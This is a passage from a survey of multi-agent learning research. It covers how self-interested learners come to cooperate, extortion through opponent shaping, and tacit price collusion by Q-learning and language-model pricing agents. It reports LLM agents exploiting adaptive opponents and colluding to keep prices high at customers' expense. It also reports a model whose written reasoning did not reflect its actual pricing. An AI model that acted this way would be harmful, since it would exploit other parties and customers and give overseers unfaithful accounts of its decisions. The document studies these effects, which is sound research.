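In Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation, 2,500 agents with random starting strategies each played all the others, and then all updated their strategies at once. A cooperative move gave the partner twice what the cooperator gave up, so the reciprocity threshold was 1/2, and only about one agent in eight started above it. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, in which agents almost always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections. Their payoffs were close to those of full cooperation.

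Cooperation collapses at first in both populations, because every agent gains by cooperating less with such random opponents. The gradient lowers both $u$ and $f$, and fast learners soon defect almost all the time. When hardly anyone cooperates, an agent's response to cooperation barely affects its payoff, while its response to defection matters in nearly every round. Against opponents that defect in all but one round in a thousand, the gradient lowers $f$ 999 times as fast as $u$. The slow learners' $u$ and $f$ have changed little by this time. These agents now lose their forgiveness ($f$) but keep most of their willingness to return cooperation ($u$), which leaves them close to tit-for-tat. With a shared learning rate, no agents are still near their starting values when the others begin to defect, and too little reciprocity survives.

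The agents close to tit-for-tat can then bring cooperation back, because their gradients depend mostly on each other. If one of two such agents happens to cooperate, they can keep returning the favour for many rounds. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, for an agent with $u = 0.9$ and no forgiveness, one opponent like itself outweighs about 42 opponents that always defect. As these agents become more reciprocal, the others start to benefit from cooperating too. Forgiveness then grows until reciprocity falls to the threshold, which in the gift game would happen at $f = 2/3$. If forgiveness rises further, some agents start to exploit it, and the rest become less forgiving again.

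To find out when the variation matters, the researchers swapped the learning rates just after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to a low shared rate, and the other population still ended in defection after switching to varied rates. Variation therefore helps during the collapse, by preserving existing reciprocity. It also helps a cooperative population recover from random disturbances. Populations with varied rates returned to full reciprocation in all 500 simulations, and those with a shared rate in none.

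Groups of 10 agents had mixed outcomes, while in groups of 1,000 the benefit of cooperation and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined the result. Even when all agents shared one learning rate, the population came close to generous tit-for-tat if the researchers added a little noise to each update, but two noisy learners on their own still learned to defect.

These agents know the exact gradient of their payoff against the whole population, which real learners would have to estimate from their own games. Their strategies also don't depend on the agent's own last move, which rules out Pavlov, the strategy that cooperating Q-learners often reach.

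### Shaping a partner's learning

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents treat all other strategies as fixed when they calculate a step. But player 1 can influence what player 2 learns. The slope of player 2's payoff is $3\rho_1 - 1$, so if player 1 raises its reciprocity $\rho_1$ above 1/3, a selfish player 2 will learn to cooperate more. Player 1 gains 3 from each additional gift. Opponent shaping includes this effect in the learning rule.

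Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters $\theta_1$ to raise its return $R_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ against the partner's current policy. A LOLA agent instead raises $R_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its return after the partner's next learning step. It assumes that this will be an ordinary gradient step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} R_2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For small steps, the LOLA agent moves in the direction

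$$\nabla_{\theta_1} R_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} R_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} R_2$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_2} R_1$ measures how player 2's policy affects player 1's return, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} R_2$ measures how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns. This last factor is zero in the one-round gift game because player 2's slope is −1 whatever player 1 does. LOLA agents therefore learn to defect, as other agents do. In the repeated game, player 2's slope depends on player 1's reciprocity, so LOLA agents can learn to reciprocate.

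Foerster and colleagues tested this in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and played it with a probability of 20.8%. In a further comparison, the researchers also paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner:

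| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary with ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA with ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA with LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A player earns more with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses, so even a selfish developer would have a reason to adopt it. The ordinary learner also gains from being paired with a LOLA agent, but less than the LOLA agent does.

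LOLA uses its partner's parameters, and it cooperates less when it has to estimate them from the partner's moves. Foerster and colleagues showed this in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins of two colours and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. When LOLA agents knew each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

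Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a simpler rule, the one Piche and colleagues later used to train language models. It assumes that the partner maximises its own return and chooses an action more often the higher its Q-value is. The rule works with advantages. An action's advantage is the return it brings minus the average return of the agent's policy in the same state. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes the probability of its action at step $t$ in proportion to its own advantage, $A_{1,t}$. Advantage Alignment replaces this number with

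$$A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_{1,k}\right) A_{2,t}$$

The sum adds up player 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent ones, and is positive if things have been going well for player 1. $A_{2,t}$ is the partner's advantage at the current step, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the partner responds to its Q-values. The product of the two advantages determines what the added term does:

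| | Action benefits the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent play was good for player 1** | more likely | less likely |
| **Recent play was bad for player 1** | less likely | more likely |

Suppose a gift has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and 3 for the partner, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If player 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the gift becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −4, and the gift becomes less likely.

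Past advantages matter because the value to the partner of its earlier moves depends on how player 1 responds to them. If a move was good for player 1, treating the partner well afterwards raises the move's Q-value for the partner, so the partner chooses it more often. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. But the method does not remove bad equilibria. Duque and colleagues proved that the added term is zero at every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, so the term cannot by itself move agents out of mutual defection.

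### From extortion to cooperation

A shaper maximises only its own reward, so it is not obvious why shaping should lead to cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-step explanation, which the gift game can illustrate.

1. **A shaper can extort a partner that adapts.** Suppose player 1 cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperated and never after it defected. A partner that always defects gets 1 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 1.8. An adaptive partner therefore learns to cooperate, and player 1 gets 3.4, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.
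2. **Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** If both players use this strategy, cooperation dies out and each gets 1. But each now faces a partner with a reciprocity of 0.6, well above 1/3, and gains by cooperating more.
3. **A mixed population supplies both pressures.** Ordinary learners make extortion profitable, which draws shapers away from constant defection. Meeting other shapers then moves them from extortion to cooperation.

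Meulemans and colleagues tested each step in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Shapers that initially always defected learned to extort ordinary learners, and pairs of extorters became cooperative when they trained against each other. Across 32 random seeds, shapers in mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups of only shapers kept defecting. Without ordinary learners, a shaper does not see its partners adjust to its behaviour from game to game, so it cannot learn that reciprocating would change how they play.

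The account also explains why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked ahead by a few of their partner's learning steps but not by many. Each agent imagines its partner learning, starting from the partner's current policy. After a few steps, the imagined partner still resembles another extorter. After many, it has become a compliant learner, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little. When the researchers froze a LOLA agent trained with 20 look-ahead steps, it extorted a new ordinary learner.

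Meulemans and colleagues also developed a shaping method that does not need the partner's parameters. The agent's memory covers many consecutive games, so it can detect signs of the partner's learning. In a two-player version of Clean Up, agents trained this way (shapers) in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. Shapers trained only with ordinary learners got them to do more than their share of the cleaning, but the ordinary learners still received more reward than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

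### Agents that don't know whom they face

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether cooperation requires separate groups of shapers and ordinary learners. A sequence model, a network that chooses each action based on the whole history of the game, could fill both roles. During a game, it can adapt to its opponent without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights between games, and through this slower process the model can learn to exploit how other agents adapt.

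The agents played games of 100 rounds. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. In half its games, a learner faced another learner. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy that consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the moves.

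Learners came to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers used. They trained small recurrent networks with 10 random seeds per method. The first method, A2C, is a standard policy-gradient method. In the second, Predictive Policy Improvement, the network learns to predict moves and rewards. The agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choices towards actions with higher simulated returns.

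The learners ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so that learners met only other learners. They also ended in mutual defection when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each learner whom it was facing, including the exact probabilities if the opponent was a fixed strategy. The second result shows that meeting varied opponents is not enough to produce cooperation. A learner that knows its opponent can treat fixed strategies and other learners separately, and no longer has to adapt to another learner's moves during the game. The other learner then cannot shape its behavior, and every learner ends up worse off than without the information.

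Weis and colleagues also produced the steps of the mechanism one at a time. A learner trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best response to each of them within a game. The researchers then froze this learner and trained a new agent to play against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative, within games as well as over the course of training. This last step was less reliable with A2C. In five runs, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defecting.

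Large language models also adapt in context and train on varied material, so Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary training could make them cooperate in a similar way. But when Piche and colleagues trained language models, each on its own reward, the models became greedy. This result does not refute the suggestion, because the models trained against copies of themselves rather than a mixed pool. It does show that a language model's earlier training cannot replace varied opponents.

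### Shaping as exploitation

Extortion may not turn into cooperation if only one agent can shape the other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small language models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One model, the opponent, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, to maximise its reward over all five, and its prompt contained a running count of earlier outcomes.

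In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The sum of rewards doubled, from 2 to about 4, but the worse-off player's reward fell by 90%. The shaper was fairly cooperative at first, then gradually cooperated less while its opponent kept cooperating. Shapers did about as well against opponents that initially cooperated only a quarter of the time.

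This goes beyond the extortion in the gift-game example, where the partner was still better off cooperating. Here the opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so its losses show a weakness in how it learned. A better learner might have avoided them.

The same method helped both players in a stag hunt. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, because 90% of the runs ended with both hunting hare, but with a shaper both earned 3.96. The shaper's best outcome was also the best for its partner, so moving the partner towards it benefited both. Garcia Segura and colleagues also achieved mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after changing the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. All these results come from one small model choosing between two actions.

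### Leaving a bad partner

An agent can also respond to defection by changing partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studied learners that cannot retaliate within the game, because each has a single probability of cooperating, whatever its partner did. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, two agents stay together if both cooperated, and otherwise the learner gets a new partner at random.

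In an episode of two rounds, cooperating costs $c$ each time (1 in the gift game). Cooperating in the first round also gives the agent a chance to keep its partner, but only if the partner cooperated too. The partners it keeps are therefore more cooperative than average. Its expected partner in the second round cooperates with a probability that is higher by the variance of the population's cooperation probabilities. If mutual cooperation pays $b$ (3 in the gift game), the total incentive to cooperate is

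$$b \cdot \mathrm{Var} - 2c$$

If all agents cooperate equally often, the variance is zero, and an old partner is no better than a new one. Cooperating then only reduces an agent's reward, so cooperation can grow only if agents vary. The variance of probabilities is at most 1/4, which occurs when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. By this formula, $b$ must be more than $8c$, although Russell and colleagues state only the weaker requirement that it exceed $4c$. The gift game, where $b$ is $3c$, meets neither requirement. Longer episodes lower the required $b$, because the agent can keep a good partner for more rounds.

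The reverse rule, which keeps two agents together only if both defected, creates the same incentive over two rounds, because defectors risk being paired with each other again. If partners always stay or always switch, the population ends up defecting.

In 30 simulations of 1,000 agents with $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, both selective rules split the population into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. The initial variance was 0.05, below the 0.067 that the formula requires, so chance differences in what the agents learned probably added the remaining variance. In another experiment, all agents started with a cooperation probability of 50%, and cooperators appeared only at higher learning rates, where larger random steps made the agents' probabilities diverge.

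### Do these agents seek a joint outcome?

Except in Garcia Segura and colleagues' modified prisoner's dilemma, none of these agents had another agent's reward in its training reward, and in this sense they do not seek a good joint outcome. Advantage Alignment's update does use the partner's advantages, but the term that contains them comes from the agent's own expected return. That term makes the agent more likely to harm its partner if recent play has gone badly for the agent.

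The researchers were looking for cooperation and chose the conditions in which selfish learning leads to it, though no agent aimed for it. They set the spread of learning rates, the number of look-ahead steps, the share of fixed opponents and the rule for leaving a partner, and several of the experiments ended in defection when one of these conditions was changed. Weis and colleagues also tuned A2C separately for each experiment and reported the best-performing settings.

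Companies that train their agents separately might not create such conditions. LOLA's results are encouraging because each side gains by adopting it, and both cooperate if both adopt it. The mixed population of Meulemans and colleagues is harder to maintain, since somebody has to supply the learners that the shapers extort. Those learners may still earn more than they would under mutual defection, but their developers would be tempted to switch to shaping, and a group of only these shapers keeps defecting. In the setup of Weis and colleagues, no learner has to accept a permanently worse role, but somebody still has to provide the random opponents and make sure the agents aren't told whom they face.

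Most of this evidence comes from two-player games with two actions. Even Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 agents play in pairs, so an agent's retaliation affects only the partner that defected. In a shared orchard, an agent that retaliates by picking more apples also harms those that held back. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a seven-player version of this setting, Commons Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters and scored 1.63, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish baseline agent scores 1. No other method scored above 0.94. The researchers selected the best of ten training runs for this test, so a typical run may score lower.

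## Is a high joint reward always good for society?

In the earlier orchard and river experiments, everyone affected by the agents' behaviour was an agent in the game. This is not true of markets where programs set the sellers' prices. When these programs learn to keep prices high, the sellers' rewards rise because their customers pay more, but the customers' losses do not appear in any agent's reward.

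### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost 2 per unit to make. If seller 1 charges $p_1$ and seller 2 charges $p_2$, seller 1 sells

$$Q_1 = 14 - 2p_1 + p_2$$

units, and the same formula with the prices swapped gives seller 2's sales. A seller that raises its price loses some customers to its rival and some altogether. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use demand of this form in their model of pricing programs.

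Seller 1's profit is $(p_1 - 2)\,Q_1$, and its most profitable price is $(18 + p_2)/4$. Each seller is charging its most profitable price only when both charge 6. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, also called the competitive price. A monopolist owning both products would charge 8 for each. Consumer surplus is the most that customers were willing to pay for their purchases minus what they paid.

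| Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Consumer surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 6 and 8 | 40 | 24 | 52 | 116 |
| 8 and 8 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 108 |

If the sellers can charge only 6 or 8, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and charging 6 is defection. If both switch from 6 to 8, their total reward rises from 64 to 72, which looks like an improvement to an experimenter who counts only the sellers' rewards. But the customers lose 28, so the total for everyone falls by 20.

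This loss comes from sales that no longer happen. At a price of 8, customers buy 12 units instead of 16. They valued the four missing units at 7 each on average, and each would have cost 2 to make, so a surplus of 4 × (7 − 2) = 20 is lost. The higher price on the remaining 12 units only moves money from customers to sellers.

Society is therefore better off when both sellers defect, though this is not the best possible outcome. If both charged 2, they would earn nothing, but consumer surplus would be 144.

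### Q-learning sellers

Sellers who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's price cuts, so high prices can be an equilibrium, just as cooperation can be in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learners reach such prices without communicating or being instructed to collude.

Two sellers each chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller's state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so it had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values to learn. The sellers chose prices at random at first and explored gradually less. A run ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The experiment covered 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration, with 1,000 runs for each.

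They measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit $\pi_N$ and 1 at the monopoly profit $\pi_M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

The average gain was between 70% and 90% for all combinations. In the example above, a gain of 85% would give each seller a profit of 35.4 instead of 32.

Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because the sellers may not have learned that a price cut would be profitable. They point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms held back output, which raised prices. Firms with no memory or no concern for the future held back even more, although the threat of punishment cannot deter such firms.

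Calvano and colleagues therefore tested their sellers in two ways. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one. They also forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it. After small cuts, both sellers went below the forced price before recovering, which one would expect from punishment but not from prices that simply drift back up.

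With medium settings, the sellers took 850,000 rounds on average to learn this, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show whether pricing software raises prices in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* for German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities in real time. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to the stations in 2017.

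The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four indicators changed abruptly within four weeks (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The indicators were how many times a day the station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.

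Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This share reflects decisions at the brand's headquarters, which should have little to do with conditions at any one station.

Adopting the software raised stations' margins by roughly 15% on average, but stations without local competitors gained nothing. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, those stations should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none did. Drivers cannot easily cut back on petrol, so much of this increase was probably a transfer from drivers to stations, with fewer lost sales than in the worked example.

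The timing suggests that the programs learned to avoid competition. In a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, margins in areas with two stations began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the programs. Stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

However, the researchers could not observe the software. As Clark and Ershov note, neighbouring stations may have bought the same product. A single program that received data from both could have coordinated their prices, which would not be a case of independent learning. The researchers also could not force a station to cut its price to see how its rival would respond.

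### Does anyone punish a price cut?

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copy a running simulated market, including each agent's memory and the random numbers still to come. They force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, then let both versions continue. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to charge 1.63. If its rival also charges 1.63 in the next round, the rival has matched the cut in full, a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

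A seller may lower its price in response to a rival's price cut even when it isn't punishing the rival. In the worked example, the most profitable price for the current round is $(18 + p_2)/4$, which falls by 0.25 for each unit that the rival takes off its price. In Tran and Yu's market, the corresponding figure is between 0.29 and 0.44. They count high prices as enforced only if the rival responds to a price cut more strongly than this and the cut leaves the seller that made it worse off.

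They used GRPO, the same kind of algorithm that made Piche and colleagues' models greedy, to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to maximise its own discounted profit. The model trained against one of three opponents: a copy of itself, a tit-for-tat player that copied the model's last price, or a cheater that charged the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. After training, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each kind. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and profits are in multiples of the competitive profit per round. The last column gives the discounted gain from a 10% price cut over nine rounds.

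| Opponent in training | Price index | Profit per round | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, and to ignore its rival's price. When the researchers multiplied costs and prices by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. The model had learned a fixed rule that happened to be good for customers at the original scale.

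Against tit-for-tat, the model learned to charge twice its cost, slightly more than a monopolist would, because tit-for-tat matched any price cut one round later. But tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model had no opportunity to learn how to respond to a cut. When the model played against a copy of itself, both kept prices high, though neither would have punished the other for undercutting. This happened in all three training runs.

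The model learned to match the cheater's price cuts. It could have earned about 5% more by starting a price war, since a price far enough below the competitive level would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds. But the model tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to cheating per run, which gave GRPO very little to reinforce. Matching was easier to discover because the cheater's last price was in the prompt, and it brought a reward as soon as the cheater returned to the monopoly price.

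The model had thus become a tit-for-tat player itself. Two copies of it could enforce high prices, though it had learned the rule only to earn more from a cheater. The agents trained against tit-for-tat earned almost the same without enforcement. Tran and Yu also put one agent of each kind in the same market. Both charged twice their cost, but undercutting the agent trained against the cheater lost money, while undercutting the other was profitable.

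Enforcement was neither reliable nor strong. The copies kept prices high in seven of the nine runs against the cheater, but prices fell to cost or below in the other two. In four of the seven, a 10% price cut lost money, twice only narrowly, and in the other three it made money. Even where a 10% cut lost money, small cuts usually made money. In the first run, a seller that cut its price by 10% gained 0.395 that round and lost 0.434 in the next, when its rival copied the cut. If the two sellers keep taking turns at the lower price, the first cut loses money only with a discount factor above 0.91.

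The researchers taught the model to start price wars by inserting them into a tenth of its responses to cheating during training. The model learned the tactic in all four runs, but its copies used it against a 10% cut from their usual price in only one run. It is therefore hard to predict from an agent's behavior in training what it will do when a rival cheats.

### How easily do high prices break down?

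The experiments so far mostly paired identical sellers. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in a market of language models based on DeepSeek-R1, whose prompts told them how far ahead to plan:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| A patient and a short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
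| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. Adding a third seller raised prices, although the models took longer to settle. Prices fell only when a fourth seller and others after it joined.

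High prices were more robust among Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. The profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four, partly because the sellers explored too little for the larger problem. With more exploration, three sellers reached almost 75%. Two sellers still had a gain of 76% when one had half the other's costs. Random entry and exit of a competitor reduced the gain more, to below 60%, and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

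Keppo and colleagues found low prices in markets that mix a language model with a Q-learner, but they observed these markets for only 1,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. The result shows that such a pair does not reach high prices quickly, but not whether it would reach them eventually.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found high prices in a harsher setting, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is roughly equal to cost. Most standard learning algorithms ended up near that price, although some needed millions of rounds. But two sellers using UCB, a rule that favours options it has tried less often, stayed close to the highest allowed price.

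Theory allows both outcomes. Even in this market, some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices, so learners with no regret in the usual sense need not compete. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that a stricter condition rules out high prices. If no seller could have gained by replacing every use of one price with another price, each earns on average at most the margin of a single price step.

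The language models set different prices depending on how the researchers deployed them. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. When the models instead received summaries and assigned probabilities to a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, prices fell towards the competitive level. Mixing two kinds of deployment did not always help customers. In some mixed markets, one model set a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less, but both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues' result therefore shows that variety among sellers is not always enough to restore competition.

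The wording of the prompt also affects prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Both versions of the prompt asked the agents to maximise long-run profit, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were considerably higher when the prompt warned against undermining profitability than when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor increases sales. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference, though at lower prices. With the profitability warning, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. Under both prompts, adding a seller that randomly entered the market pushed prices below the competitive level for a market with that extra seller.

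### Why prices and profits are not enough

Keppo and colleagues argue that prices are the right thing to measure, because high prices harm customers whatever process produces them. This is a good reason to judge present harm by outcomes. In the worked example, customers lose 28 whether the sellers fear punishment or have never thought of undercutting. But predicting whether prices will stay high requires knowing why the sellers keep them high. If a newcomer can undercut without a response, it has a reason to do so, and the high price may soon fall. If the other seller matches every cut, the newcomer may do better by charging the high price too.

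Tran and Yu found another case where outcomes are misleading. In their simulated financial market, traders can earn more together if each places smaller orders. Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel, yet did not respond when one of them traded more aggressively. Learners that optimized only the current round's reward placed even smaller orders. Random price movements had made large orders look bad early on, so the learners stopped trying them. As in Banchio and Mantegazza's spontaneous coupling, the joint gain came from errors in what the agents had learned.

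Past prices cannot settle the matter either. Fish and colleagues found that their agents' prices tended to follow the rival's previous price, which is consistent with rewards and punishments. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a language model told to consider only the current round.

What language models write about their decisions is not always a reliable guide to their behavior. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model that colluded most openly stated that it intended to cooperate, but its written reasoning did not accurately reflect how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning most accurately reflected its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level, so faithful reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but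 only GPT-5.2 actually retaliated.

When the researchers forced 10% price cuts, GPT-5.2 matched the cuts in full. It still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level, so a willingness to punish is not enough to produce high prices. In four further tests from one of the two cartel-like sessions, the researchers kept the model's notes, including its plan to match cuts, but told it that only the current round's profit counted. Its response fell to about 0.40 per unit of price cut, roughly that of a seller that ignored future profits.

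A test that forces a one-round price cut would miss a strategy that punishes only repeated undercutting, and no one can copy a real market with all its sellers and customers. Tran and Yu suggest testing real companies' agents in a replica of their market, or comparing what happens after price cuts in similar markets.

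## Why not reward every agent with the group's total?

Selfish training goes wrong when agents ignore what their actions do to others. An obvious remedy is to train every agent on the sum of all task rewards. In the gift game, both players then get the same training reward:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6 | 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4 | 2 |

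When each player is trained on the group's total, giving raises its training reward by 2 whatever the other player does, so cooperation is dominant. The players need no memory or threat of punishment to cooperate. Training on the group's average instead of its sum halves every reward but doesn't change which action is better.

With a common reward, no agent can gain at another's expense. Garrido-Merchán proves that the welfare optimum is then always an equilibrium. However, learners can still get stuck at a worse equilibrium, and a total that depends on many agents can be hard to learn from.

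### The climbing game

A common reward makes the stag hunt easier without removing its bad equilibrium. The total is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they split up, so if both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone. But hunting stag is now the better choice when the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/8, rather than 3/4 under individual rewards. Learners that start by choosing at random would therefore move towards hunting stag.

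If failed coordination is costly enough, a random start leads away from the optimum. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with the climbing game, where both players receive the number in the cell:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
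| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. But an independent learner sees only its own action and the reward, so its estimate for an action is an average over whatever its partner happens to do. If the partner picks each action a third of the time, the averages are:

| Action | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 |
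| B | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67 |
| C | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 |

Both players therefore start to favour C, which earns them 5. If player 2 keeps choosing C, player 1 can get 6 by switching to B, and player 2 can then raise the reward to 7 by switching to B as well. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path and stayed at 7. If one player tries A while the other chooses B, both get −30. If player 2 mixed A with B, A would be player 1's best choice only if player 2 chose A more than 73% of the time.

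Claus and Boutilier argued that Q-learners whose exploration fades suitably almost surely reach an equilibrium in games like this, though not necessarily the best one. They also tested learners that observe their partner's action and keep a separate estimate for each pair of actions. Such learners can have a higher estimate for a better pair and still not reach it, because they value each action by its expected reward given the partner's past behaviour.

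More optimistic learners can do better. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, compared several variants of Q-learning in the climbing game, with 500 trials each. They also tested versions in which some or all of the rewards vary randomly around the same averages. The table shows how often the players learned to choose A and A:

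| Algorithm | Fixed rewards | Some random rewards | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Never lowers an estimate | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Lowers estimates more slowly than it raises them | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Tracks how often an action earns its highest reward | 100% | 100% | 58% |

A learner that never lowers an estimate ignores the −30 it gets when its partner explores. This works if rewards are fixed, but if they are random, the estimates reflect only the luckiest rounds. The climbing game remains a standard test, and *QSIM* (2026) uses it to check whether a new algorithm can escape the inferior pair of actions.

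### One agent's effect among many

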